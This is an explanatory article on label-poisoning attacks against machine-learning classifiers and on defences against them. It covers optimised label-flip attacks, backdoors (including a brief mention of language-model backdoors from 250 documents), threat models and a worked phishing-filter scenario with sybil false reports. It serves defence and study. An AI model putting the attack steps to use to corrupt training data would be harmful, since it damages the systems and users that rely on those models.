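# Defences against training-label poisoning in machine learning pipelines

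## How wrong labels change a trained model

Label poisoning is an attack in which someone deliberately causes some of a model's training data to be mislabelled in order to change the trained model. It threatens any system that learns from labelled examples, including spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers. Training uses the wrong labels in the same way as the correct ones, so the attacker can change the model's behaviour without needing access to the finished model. Defenders try to keep wrong labels out, find and remove the ones that get in, or limit the harm they do.

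NIST (2025), the US standards agency, considers all kinds of poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world because they require some control over training, but it lists several that happened. Around 2016, for instance, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam classifier.

### Examples, labels and boundaries

A supervised model learns from *training examples*. Each example pairs an item with a *label*, the answer the model should give for that item. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) uses the example of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog". The model receives each item as a list of measured properties, called *features*, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture or the permissions a phone app requests. A *classifier* is a model whose answer is one of a fixed set of categories.

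Suppose a scanner classifies files by one feature, a suspicion score, and analysts have labelled six files. The benign files score 0, 1 and 2, and the malicious ones 8, 9 and 10. A simple training procedure averages the scores in each class, which gives 1 and 9, and sets a cutoff midway between them, at 5. The resulting model classifies any file above 5 as malicious. This cutoff is its *decision boundary*, the point where its output changes. With two features the boundary would be a line or curve, and with thousands it would be a surface with too many dimensions to draw.

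Most training procedures choose the boundary using a *loss*, a number that measures how bad an answer is. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Training searches for the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Because this search can use only the recorded labels, Diochnos distinguishes a classifier's *risk*, its average loss against honest labels, from its *disagreement rate*, the same average calculated against labels that may be false. A classifier can agree perfectly with a poisoned data set and still give wrong answers.

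### Accidental noise

Most wrong labels are accidents. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to find suspicious labels in the test sets of ten widely used data sets and had five crowd workers judge each label they checked. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. Training labels can have higher error rates. In CIFAR-10N, a version of a standard image collection that keeps crowd workers' mistakes, 17.23% of images have a wrong label if the first one submitted is used, according to *LARP* (2025), a paper on filtering training data.

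*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) lists distorted decision boundaries and overly complex models among the documented effects of wrong labels. But training tolerates purely random errors surprisingly well. Suppose every label in a two-class problem flips independently with probability $\eta$, where $\eta$ is below one half. A classifier whose true error rate is $R$ will then disagree with a share $\eta + (1-2\eta)R$ of the recorded labels. If $\eta$ is 20%, a classifier that errs 5% of the time disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one that errs 30% of the time disagrees with 38%. The better classifier still disagrees with fewer labels, so with enough data, minimising the loss still finds it. Diochnos gives this preserved ordering as the reason plain loss minimisation works under random noise.

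Northcutt and colleagues found that accidental labelling mistakes are mostly systematic. For example, a labeller is far more likely to call a tiger a cheetah than a CD player. An attacker's errors are even less random, because the attacker can choose the ones that do the most damage. No one can tell from a single wrong label whether the annotator was tired or hostile.

### Ways in and aims

The simplest attack is the *label flip*, which changes one training example's label but not the example itself. If a mail provider trains on spam reports, someone who reports a genuine invoice as spam has flipped a label.

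In *label spoofing*, the attacker alters the example itself so that an uncompromised labelling system gives it the wrong label. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for harmless Android apps that carry a recognisable piece of known malware. Antivirus engines correctly spot the piece and flag the app, so a detector trained on their verdicts learns from a false label.

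In a *clean-label attack*, the attacker changes training examples but their labels remain correct. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) imagine a retailer who wants a company's spam filter to block a competitor's mail. The retailer can add to the filter's training data by emailing the company's employees, and every one of those emails may be labelled correctly.

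NIST defines clean-label poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. Spoofing would fit that definition, but Lan and colleagues separate it from both clean-label attacks and label flips because the attacker gets the labelling system itself to produce the desired label. The distinction matters to a defender because careful expert review can correct a spoofed app's label but only confirms the label of a clean-label poison.

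Attackers also differ in what they want from the trained model. An *availability attack* lowers its accuracy in general. NIST describes an early example in which attackers padded spam emails with words from legitimate mail, so that the filter trained on them began to block legitimate mail too. A *targeted attack* changes the model's answer only on chosen inputs, as when a face recognition system at a building entrance mistakes one particular visitor for somebody else. A *backdoor* is a learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the *trigger*. The same face recognition system might work normally until someone puts on a certain pair of sunglasses. Backdoor attackers usually alter both the training images and their labels, though the attacker in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) changes 1,500 of 50,000 labels and no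 images.

### The attacker's problem

An attacker who can afford only a few flips has to decide which labels to change. In 2012 Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, wrote this decision down as a two-level optimisation, one problem nested inside another:

$$\max_{z}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in T} V\big(y,\, f_z(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i z_i \le C,\quad z_i\in\{0,1\}$$

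$$\text{where}\quad f_z = \arg\min_{f}\ \gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n} V\big(y_i(1-2z_i),\, f(x_i)\big) + \lVert f\rVert^2$$

The second line describes ordinary training. Each label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and setting $z_i$ to 1 reverses it. Training picks the classifier $f$ that minimises the loss $V$ on the labels after any flips, plus a penalty $\lVert f\rVert^2$ on complicated classifiers; $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. In the first line, the attacker chooses the flips $z$ that maximise the resulting classifier's loss on a set of items $T$ with their true labels. Each flip has a cost or risk $c_i$, and the total may not exceed $C$. If every $c_i$ is 1, $C$ is the *poisoning budget*, the number of examples the attacker can affect.

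The attacker's aim depends on $T$. Lan and colleagues use a closely related formula in which the whole test set represents an availability attack and a single item represents a targeted attack. Defences change other parts of the formula. Access controls raise the costs $c_i$, correcting a label sets its $z_i$ back to 0, and a training procedure that is more tolerant of wrong labels replaces the second line.

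The six files illustrate the nesting. Suppose the attacker wants to get a new malicious file with a score of 6 past the classifier. Each possible change requires retraining the classifier, which here means recomputing the two averages.

| Files relabelled as benign | Benign mean | Malicious mean | Cut | New file at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 5 | Caught |
| 10 | 3.25 | 8.5 | 5.875 | Caught |
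| 8 | 2.75 | 9.5 | 6.125 | Missed |
| 9 and 10 | 4.4 | 8 | 6.2 | Missed |

Relabelling file 10 raises the benign mean more than relabelling file 8 does, but it also removes the highest score from the malicious class, which lowers the malicious mean and pulls the cut back. Relabelling file 8 raises both means and moves the cut past 6, almost as far as relabelling files 9 and 10 together. The effect therefore depends on which labels the attacker flips as well as how many. All six original files still fall on the correct side of every cut in the table, so someone who tested the poisoned classifier on those files, with their true labels, would find no errors.

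Xiao and colleagues measured the same effect on *support vector machines* (SVMs), classifiers that place the boundary so as to leave a wide margin between the classes. They trained on 100 artificial points and flipped 20 of the labels. Flipping 20 at random hardly changed the error rate on 800 test points. Choosing the flips by approximately solving the two-level problem raised the error of an SVM with a curved boundary from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another, where guessing would give 50%. On many of ten real data sets, 20 chosen flips among 200 training labels made this type of SVM no more accurate than guessing.

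In the six-file example, the most damaging single flip was the malicious file nearest the boundary, but their results show that this pattern does not hold for SVMs. Flipping the nearest examples was the least effective strategy against SVMs, because a standard SVM tolerates some errors close to its boundary. Flipping the farthest examples did more harm, and the optimised choice did more still, especially on small budgets. The labels most worth protecting therefore depend on the training procedure, so a defender cannot rely on guarding only the borderline cases.

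Finding the best set of label flips is hard for an attacker, because each flip can change the classifier and therefore how much damage every other flip would do. Xiao and colleagues tried an exhaustive search for the best 20 flips among 300 labels, which meant more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation. Practical attacks are therefore approximations. The damage measured in an experiment is a lower bound on what the best flips could do, and a defence that stops one approximate attack may still fail against a better one.

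### From worm signatures to surveys

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) made deliberately wrong labels a separate subject of study in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*. They showed that an adversary who controlled some of the training data could subvert an SVM, and proposed a simple correction to the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between examples that an SVM uses, as a defence. The same three researchers then studied specially crafted training points in *Poisoning Attacks Against Support Vector Machines* (2012).

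Backdoor attacks followed in 2017, and clean-label attacks on neural networks soon after. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) reviews more than 100 papers and credits the 2011 work with the original label-flip attack. It also notes that, despite the SVM results, it was still unclear in 2022 whether availability attacks could seriously damage deep neural networks in practical settings, where an attacker rarely controls a large share of the data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the coverage of attacks to large language models but deliberately omits defences.

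### Measuring damage and detection

Two figures measure how poisoning affects a model. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test examples that the trained model classifies correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. An availability attack lowers clean accuracy, while a targeted attack or a backdoor may leave it almost unchanged. For each of 1,099 target pictures, Shafahi and colleagues added one poisoned picture to the training data and retrained the last layer of an image network to tell dogs from fish. The attack succeeded every time, yet clean accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average, from 99.5%. The setting favoured the attacker because the layer had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures. When the researchers trained all the layers of a different network, they needed about 50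 poisoned pictures to reach success rates of up to 60%.

Detection needs other measures. A *label audit* scores each training label by how likely it is to be wrong, and the defender can flag every label that scores above some threshold. The *true positive rate*, or recall, is the share of wrong labels that the audit flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of correct labels that it flags by mistake. (For a malware detector, the same terms refer to malicious and benign files.) Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The *AUROC* is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

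AUROC can make an audit look better than it is when wrong labels are rare. If 1,500 of 50,000 labels are wrong, an audit that flags 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones will catch 1,350 wrong labels but also flag 2,425 correct ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, is only about 36%. The *AUPRC*, the area under the curve of precision against recall, reveals this problem because it accounts for how rare wrong labels are. An audit that scored these labels at random would have an AUROC of about 0.5 and an AUPRC of about 0.03.

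All of these measures are reliable only if the tester knows the right answers. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on test images whose original labels were wrong, larger models scored higher than smaller ones against the original labels but lower against the corrected ones. The larger models had learned more of the labellers' systematic mistakes, which raised their scores when the test labels contained the same mistakes.

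## Finding who can change labels and features

A *threat model* is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can change. Without one, an owner may watch paid annotators closely but overlook that anyone with a free account can submit labels.

The talk *Threat Modeling in the Age of AI* (2024) uses four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. For label poisoning, a team can answer the first two in four steps:

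1. Name the predictions that matter most and who would gain from changing them.
2. Draw the path of a label from its origin to the training run.
3. At each point on the path, list who can write to the label, how many examples they can affect and whether anyone would notice.
4. For each plausible attacker, write down a goal, a poisoning budget and the assumed knowledge.

Microsoft also advises teams to start by identifying what they want to protect, because teams often neglect abstract assets such as the correctness of a system's answers. The review questions in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* include how the owner would know if someone tampered with the data, and whether the system trains on user inputs. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, the security consultant Adam Shostack objects that a list of review questions suggests a final check before launch, and he would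 prefer that teams ask them early. During design, a team can still choose a different source of labels.

### The path of a label

An email's spam label starts with a user clicking "report spam". A server records the click, and a program combines it with other people's clicks on the same message. A database stores the result until another program picks the next set of training examples. At each step, somebody can *write to* the label, either by editing it or by altering the email so that an honest labeller judges it differently.

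The steps differ in how many people have write access and how much each person can change. Anyone with an account can click the button, but each click affects only one message. Any of the few engineers who can edit the database could change every label in it, as could anyone who stole an engineer's password. The program that picks training examples needs its own entry on the map, because whoever controls it can bias the training set without changing any labels, by leaving out correctly labelled examples.

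Most labels come from one of six origins:

| Origin | Who can write to the label | What limits the number of examples | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | The annotator, a manager, or someone with a stolen login | Each person's share of the work | Disagreement with others who label the same item |
| User reports | Anyone with an account | Number of accounts, and reports per account | Bursts of reports from new or linked accounts |
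| Third-party scanners | Anyone who can submit a file, and the scanner's maker | Limits on submissions | Conflicting verdicts from other scanners |
| Another model | Whoever can change that model, its instructions or its inputs | Often nothing, as one model may label the whole set | People checking a sample |
| Public datasets | The publisher, the contributors and the host of the files | Each contributor's share of the data | A mismatch with a trusted earlier copy |
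| Clients with private labels | Each client | Number of clients the attacker controls | Unusual model updates |

For *paid annotators*, who also supply the preference labels that train chatbots, the budget depends on how the pipeline combines their answers. Suppose 50 people split 100,000 pictures of cats and dogs evenly, with one person labelling each picture. A dishonest annotator can mislabel 2,000 pictures. If three people label each picture and the majority decides, everyone labels 6,000 pictures, but the dishonest annotator decides the label only when the other two disagree. If they disagree on 5% of those pictures, the budget falls to 300 pictures.

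*User reports* can leave spam mislabelled when too few people file them. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, gives an early account of Google's email filter, which learned from clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Many Gmail users clicked rarely or never. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, and the provider carelessly treats unreported mail as legitimate, most copies enter the training data with the wrong label. A spammer can benefit from this without owning any accounts, but spammers were also able to get accounts in large numbers. Google required new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups, but spammers still created thousands of accounts by passing the puzzles to people.

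An attacker can also poison a filter through a user's honest corrections. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) tested POPFile, a filter that each user trains. They sent it three spam messages, each padded with many repeats of a common word, and the filter let all three through. They then marked the messages as spam, as a careful user would, and POPFile went on to classify a genuine email containing those words as spam. This was a clean-label attack because the labels were correct, and it needed only three examples because POPFile counted every repetition of a word. An estimate of an attacker's budget should therefore include how much one example can affect the filter, as well as how many examples the attacker can supply.

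When *another model* supplies the labels, an attacker can influence them by choosing the model's inputs. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, tested a spam filter that retrained on its own verdicts, with no person checking the labels. Flooding it with one-word spam messages lowered the share of real spam it caught from 99.80% to under 97%. The attack is impractical because it took 341,700 extra messages and got only 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. A person could not reasonably label that many extra messages, but the filter labelled them automatically and for free.

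Outsiders can also submit files to public *third-party scanners* and sometimes influence their verdicts, as Lan and colleagues showed with label spoofing. *Public datasets* may have thousands of contributors. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public data used for training.

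*Clients with private labels* take part in *federated learning*, in which devices or organisations train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. A client can train on false labels, or it can skip the labels and send a malicious update directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call *model poisoning*. Either way, the server receives only an update. An attacker usually needs to control a large percentage of clients to lower the shared model's overall accuracy. Most backdoors fade if the attacker's clients stop taking part regularly, so the owner should record the number of clients and how often each one participates.

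### What the attacker knows and can change

Two attackers who introduce the same number of false labels can do very different amounts of damage. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) describe an attacker's strength along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL. They also wrote a questionnaire for designing experiments that is easy to adapt into questions for a system's owner.

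| Dimension | Definition | Questions for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| **F**eature knowledge | The part of the feature set that the attacker knows | Which features could we keep secret? Can an outsider learn their exact values? |
| **A**lgorithm knowledge | What the attacker knows about the training procedure and the model | Is the type of model public? Are the training procedure and the model's parameters secret? |
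| **I**nstance knowledge | The labelled training examples available to the attacker | Is any of our training data public? Could an outsider collect enough similar data to train a good substitute? |
| **L**everage | The part of the feature set that the attacker can change | Which features can an outsider change? What else changes when they do? |

The first three dimensions affect how the attacker plans. An attacker who cannot see the real model trains a substitute and tests the attack on it. If the substitute uses different features, a different algorithm or different examples, the attacker may misjudge what the poison will do to the real model. Leverage affects what the attacker can build. Features outside the attacker's control can cancel out the effect of the altered ones, so an attacker with little leverage may need more poisoned examples.

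Knowing a feature and being able to change it are separate abilities. Suciu and colleagues give the example of a system that uses several vulnerability databases to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit. An outsider may be able to read an entry in such a database but not edit it. An attacker may also be able to change features without seeing them. For example, a malware detector may run each file in a sealed environment and record its behaviour as secret features, which the malware's author can change by rewriting the file.

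Changing one feature can also change others. Someone who posts fake tweets to alter the frequency of certain words also increases the number of tweets, which may be a feature too. An owner who lists these links may find that a change the attacker needs would also raise an alarm.

Suciu and colleagues used FAIL to test attackers with partial knowledge and control. In their poisoning scenario, someone other than the attacker assigns the labels, so a pipeline owner worried about label flips has to add two entries to FAIL, one for which labels the attacker controls and one for how many.

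### NIST's goals and capabilities

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives standard names to the rest of the threat model. It divides the goals of attackers on predictive systems into three classes. Availability attacks aim for an *availability breakdown*, which disrupts the service for everyone. Targeted attacks and backdoors aim for an *integrity violation*, which makes the model produce the answers the attacker wants. A *privacy compromise* leaks information about the training data or the model. Poisoners rarely seek a privacy compromise for its own sake, but an attacker who first copies the model by querying it gains knowledge of the algorithm for a later poisoning attack.

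The taxonomy also has six capabilities:

- *Training data control* means inserting or modifying training examples.
- *Label limit* describes whether the attacker lacks control over the labels of those examples, as in a clean-label attack.
- *Model control* means changing the model's parameters, for instance through a federated client's updates.
- *Testing data control* means altering the inputs the finished model receives.
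- *Source code control* means changing the training program or a library it uses.
- *Query access* means submitting inputs and seeing the model's answers.

An attacker normally needs to control both training and test data to use a backdoor, because the trigger has to appear in both. An owner should therefore check whether the people who can change labels can also send inputs to the finished model. For a public email service, they almost always can.

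Vassilev and colleagues call an attack *white-box* if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, *black-box* if the attacker has almost none, and *gray-box* if it is anything in between. They cite FAIL as a way to describe the gray-box range. They recommend white-box analysis for testing a system against the worst case, including an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and plans around it. Suciu and colleagues worry that always assuming an all-knowing attacker gives researchers an inaccurate picture of the danger to real systems, whose owners keep some features and data private.

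Both concerns are reasonable, and an owner can address them by treating the entries differently. The owner can check and enforce the budget and the attacker's write access, but can only guess at the attacker's knowledge, and that guess can suddenly become wrong if an employee leaves or a document leaks. It makes sense to test a defence first with the knowledge the attacker probably has and then with full knowledge, to see whether it works only while some information stays secret.

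A *subpopulation attack* targets every input that shares certain features, such as all messages that mention one company. Vassilev and colleagues report that for text and tabular data, this can work through label flips alone, with minimal knowledge of the model and a number of poisoned examples proportional to the size of the group. An attacker therefore needs few poisoned examples to target a small group, even in a very large training set.

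### Documented cases

*Attacks against machine learning* (2018), by Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, gives the clearest first-hand account of label poisoning against a working system. Bursztein wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting massive numbers of spam emails as "not spam", which flips their labels. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not give the number of false reports or say whether any attempt changed what the filter delivered.

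Vassilev and colleagues describe a mass emailing around 2016, which may have been a separate campaign. They do not mention false reports, so Bursztein's account, which comes from inside the company, is the better evidence about labels.

People also use false reports to harm legitimate content. Bursztein describes users of the forum 4chan leaving thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push down CNN's app in two app stores. They were targeting the app's ranking, but any model trained on those ratings would also have learned from them.

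A second case involved VirusTotal, a service that checks submitted files with many antivirus engines. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee found that someone had used an automatic tool to produce mutated copies of a piece of ransomware. Some copies could not run, yet the service still classified them as the same ransomware family. This is good evidence that a source many detectors learn from contained misleading examples with unreliable labels, but it does not establish how much those examples harmed any detector trained on them.

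The record for early spam filters is longer but harder to interpret. A *Bayesian* filter uses mail that the user has already sorted to estimate how strongly each word indicates spam. In December 2003, users of one such filter, SpamBayes, discussed why spammers had begun adding random dictionary words to their messages. One suspected that spammers were trying to poison the filter's statistics so that more spam would get through. Kindred (2003), in *Is this a sign of future problems ?*, wondered if they instead wanted to make filters block genuine mail. A month later vogt (2004), in *spam with anti-bayesian parts*, reported that messages with two lines of advertising and twenty of random words had passed a filter that rated them 70% likely to be spam. Zdziarski (2004) replied the same day that the trick still worked on poorly written filters but made spam easier for modern ones to identify.

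These messages show that spammers padded their mail, but they may only have wanted to get that day's message delivered, not to corrupt later training. Measurements of the damage come from experiments, which Graham-Cumming reviewed in 2006. In two tests by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, adding common words to spam cut a filter's precision from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%, so the filter classified more genuine mail as spam. But Lowd and Meek found that regular retraining defeated the attacks they tried, even when the new training data was poisoned. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable". Two years later Nelson, Barreno and colleagues weakened that conclusion by making SpamBayes useless with access to only 1% of its training messages.

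The closest public reports from 2025 and 2026 concern text gathered for language models, and none confirms that false labels damaged a trained model. In January 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) described a project that asks website owners to feed faulty code to the programs that collect training data, but its effect was still unknown. In August, *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) covered a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and a false AI search summary about Donald Trump's death. A search summary can repeat a false web page without any retraining, so this does not show that a model was poisoned. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) cites a figure of 250 tampered documents for opening a backdoor in a language model. That figure comes from a study by the Alan Turing Institute,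 the AI Security Institute and Anthropic, not from an attack.

Very few cases are public, and they are poor evidence of how common label poisoning is. The victim usually holds the only records and has little reason to publish them. A successful targeted attack may leave accuracy on clean data almost unchanged, so the victim may never look for a cause. The public cases are therefore likely to be the large, clumsy ones. They do show that people with money at stake attack labels through channels open to anyone. Vassilev and colleagues add that the attackers in the real incidents they list, including those at Gmail and VirusTotal, relied on the systems being updated continuously. An owner can use these cases to decide which entry points to examine first, but not to estimate the probability of an attack.

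### A threat model for a phishing filter

Suppose an email provider retrains its phishing filter every Sunday on 50,000 labelled messages from the past week. Users label 30,000 of them, clicking "phishing" on 24,000 and "not phishing" on 6,000 that the filter wrongly caught. The provider samples the other 20,000 from 10 million unreported messages and treats them as legitimate. These figures are invented, but a real provider could get its own from its logs.

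A criminal group wants the filter to let through phishing messages that imitate one bank. It controls 300 accounts, each of which can make five false reports a week without standing out. The group sends these messages to its own accounts and marks them "not phishing", which produces 1,500 false labels a week. It sends another 50,000 to real customers who never report them. These make up 0.5% of unreported mail, so about 100 will be in the provider's sample with a false "legitimate" label.

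The group's 1,600 labels are only 3.2% of the training set. But if honest users correctly report 2,000 messages that imitate this bank, the group has written 1,600 of the 3,600 labels on such messages, or 44%. The 44% matters more for a targeted attack, so a provider that calculated only the 3.2% would underestimate the threat. Even 3.2% is above the 1% that Nelson and colleagues needed, although they attacked a different filter by a different method.

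The provider's written threat model might look like this:

| Entry | Assumption |
|---|---|
| What to protect | Correct blocking of phishing mail that imitates the bank |
| Attacker | A criminal group that already sends such mail |
| Goal | Targeted attack: get its own messages delivered (an integrity violation in NIST's terms) |
| Entry points | "Not phishing" clicks from its own accounts, and phishing mail that nobody reports |
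| Budget | 1,600 false labels a week: 3.2% of all labels, 44% of those on mail imitating the bank |
| Other capabilities | Can write future inputs and query the filter; cannot reach the model, the code or the label database |
| Feature knowledge | Knows that the filter uses text, links and sender reputation, but not the exact reputation scores |
| Algorithm knowledge | Knows the type of classifier, but not its parameters |
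| Instance knowledge | Has its own messages and public phishing collections, but not other users' reports |
| Leverage | Can change the text and links in its messages, and its senders' reputations |
| Chance of notice | Low: staff check overall accuracy each week, but not accuracy for each imitated company |
| Not covered | Dishonest staff, and people who report a competitor's genuine mail as phishing |

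Outsiders may be able to influence sender reputation, which is easy to miss when filling in the leverage entry. Taylor and colleagues explain that Gmail calculated reputation partly from users' clicks. If this provider does the same, each false report changes a feature as well as a label. The group also writes messages that the trained filter will classify, so it could attempt a backdoor by putting the same pattern in those messages and in its training messages.

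Weekly retraining gives the group regular feedback too. Graham-Cumming distinguished passive attacks on spam filters from active ones, in which the spammer learns which messages arrived, and found that the active ones worked far better. The usual remedy was to stop this information from reaching the sender, for example by blocking remote images. That would not help here, because the group owns some of the receiving accounts and can check every Monday which of its messages reached the inbox.

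## Securing the people and systems that supply labels

In the phishing example, the criminal group got 1,600 false labels a week into the training set because the provider counted every report and treated all unreported mail as legitimate. Before running any statistical checks, an owner can reduce the number of labels an attacker can falsify by controlling who labels which items, how many people label each one and who can change a label afterwards.

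### Random assignment and repeated votes

Annotators who choose their own items can concentrate their votes. Suppose there are two possible labels, five people label every item and the majority decides. Honest annotators never err, but 20% of the annotators collude and cast 20% of the votes. If the colluders pick their items, they can put three votes on each of a third of the items and win all of them. If a program assigns the items at random, they win only where at least three of them happen to get the same item:

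$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{5-k}=0.0512+0.0064+0.0003\approx 5.8\%$$

Random assignment therefore cuts the damage from 33% of items to 5.8%, and the colluders can no longer decide which items those are.

Extra votes help, but by less each time, and the owner pays for every vote. If 20% of annotators collude, they would win 20% of items with one vote per item, 10.4% with three, 3.3% with seven and 2.0% with nine. Honest mistakes make the results worse. If honest annotators independently err on 10% of items, five votes give the wrong answer on 13.8% of items, compared with 0.9% if nobody colludes. If 40% of annotators collude, five votes give the wrong answer on 31.7% of items even if honest annotators make no mistakes.

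One person may also run many of the accounts, which is known as a *Sybil attack*. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a defence that groups accounts with similar behaviour and uses test questions to find the fraudulent groups. Another survey, *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), covers a method that estimates how likely people are to be colluding, based on who has worked on the same tasks before, and recommends teams whose members are unlikely to be colluding.

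### Limits on accounts and separate approval

An email provider cannot assign spam reports at random, because users choose what to report, but it can limit how much each account counts. If the provider in the phishing example counted only one "not phishing" report per account each week, the group's 1,500 false reports would fall to 300. Including the 100 unreported messages, the group would then supply 400 of the 2,400 labels on mail imitating the bank, or about 17% instead of 44%. The provider would lose some honest corrections, and the group could get back to 1,500 counted reports by opening another 1,200 accounts, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to get.

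Inside the organisation, the main danger is a person who can change the training set without anyone else's approval. One remedy is to have annotators submit labels to a holding area, where someone who cannot edit labels approves each batch before training. A dishonest annotator can then poison the training set only if the approver helps or misses the false labels.

Programs need access limits too. In a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) suggests giving each training pipeline its own identity and restricting service accounts to specific datasets. An attacker who steals one labelling tool's password could then reach only that tool's data. NIST planned a full draft by mid-2026, but in October its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)*, still had only the outline.

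### Estimating each annotator's errors

Majority voting gives careful and careless annotators the same weight. The *Dawid–Skene method*, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1979, estimates each annotator's error rates and the true labels together, without an answer key. It describes annotator $i$ by a *confusion matrix* $\pi^i$, in which $\pi^i_{pq}$ is the probability that the annotator answers $q$ when the true label is $p$. The calculation has four steps:

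1. Start with the vote shares. If three of five annotators call message $j$ phishing, set the probability $T_{jp}$ that its true label $p$ is "phishing" to 60%.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and estimate each annotator's error rates from them. Here $J_i$ is the set of items that annotator $i$ labelled, and $c_{ij}$ is the answer they gave on item $j$:

$$\pi^i_{pq}=\frac{\sum_{j\in J_i}T_{jp}\,\mathbf{1}[c_{ij}=q]}{\sum_{j\in J_i}T_{jp}}$$

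   Also estimate how common each label is, $\rho_p$, by averaging $T_{jp}$ over all items.

3. Treat the error rates as correct and recalculate the probability of each label, multiplying over the annotators $I_j$ who labelled the item and scaling the results to add up to 1:

$$T_{jp}\propto\rho_p\prod_{i\in I_j}\pi^i_{p\,c_{ij}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then give each item its most probable label.

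Suppose both labels are equally common, and the method has estimated that Ana is right 95% of the time and Ben and Carl 60% of the time. Ana calls a message phishing and the other two call it legitimate. The product for "phishing" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and for "legitimate" it is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The message is therefore phishing with probability 0.152/0.170, or 89%, although the majority voted the other way. The same arithmetic can also make use of an annotator who is almost always wrong, because their vote for one label is strong evidence for the other.

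The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if the annotators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. Colluders break this condition because they copy each other. Suppose three colluders have reached an estimated accuracy of 90% by answering most items honestly. On one item they agree to give the wrong label, and two honest annotators, also rated at 90%, give the right one. The method counts three independent votes against two and assigns 90% probability to the wrong label. If it counted the colluders as one source, it would assign 90% to the right label. Colluders who win enough votes in step 1 also distort step 2, because the method then judges everyone else against the colluders' answers and underestimates the accuracy of honest annotators.

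The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes colluding annotators as particularly harmful to methods that rely on independence between annotators, and some newer methods it covers filter them out as outliers. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) tries to identify colluders from their answers alone, and assumes independence only for honest annotators. The method requires more than $K^2$ honest annotators for $K$ labels, so at least five for two labels and at least 101 for ten. It also assumes that adversaries cannot see honest annotators' answers.

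### Experiments with hostile crowds

Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared eight ways of combining crowd workers' answers, including majority voting and Dawid–Skene. They added simulated attackers to two real sets of answers, with attackers making up as much as 60% of the workers. In one set, 176 people had judged whether pairs of product descriptions matched, with three answers per pair. In the other, 85 people had classified tweets about companies as positive or negative, with 20 answers per tweet. The original workers in both sets were right about 80% of the time.

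When the attackers always lied, Dawid–Skene was among the best methods. On the product pairs, the area under its accuracy curve as the share of attackers rose from 0 to 50% was 42.9, compared with 34.8 for majority voting. On the tweets, which had many more answers per item, the two methods scored almost the same, at 34.0 and 32.9. Methods that estimate workers' reliability stayed accurate when there were few attackers, but their accuracy fell to zero once attackers made up more than 40% to 50% of the crowd.

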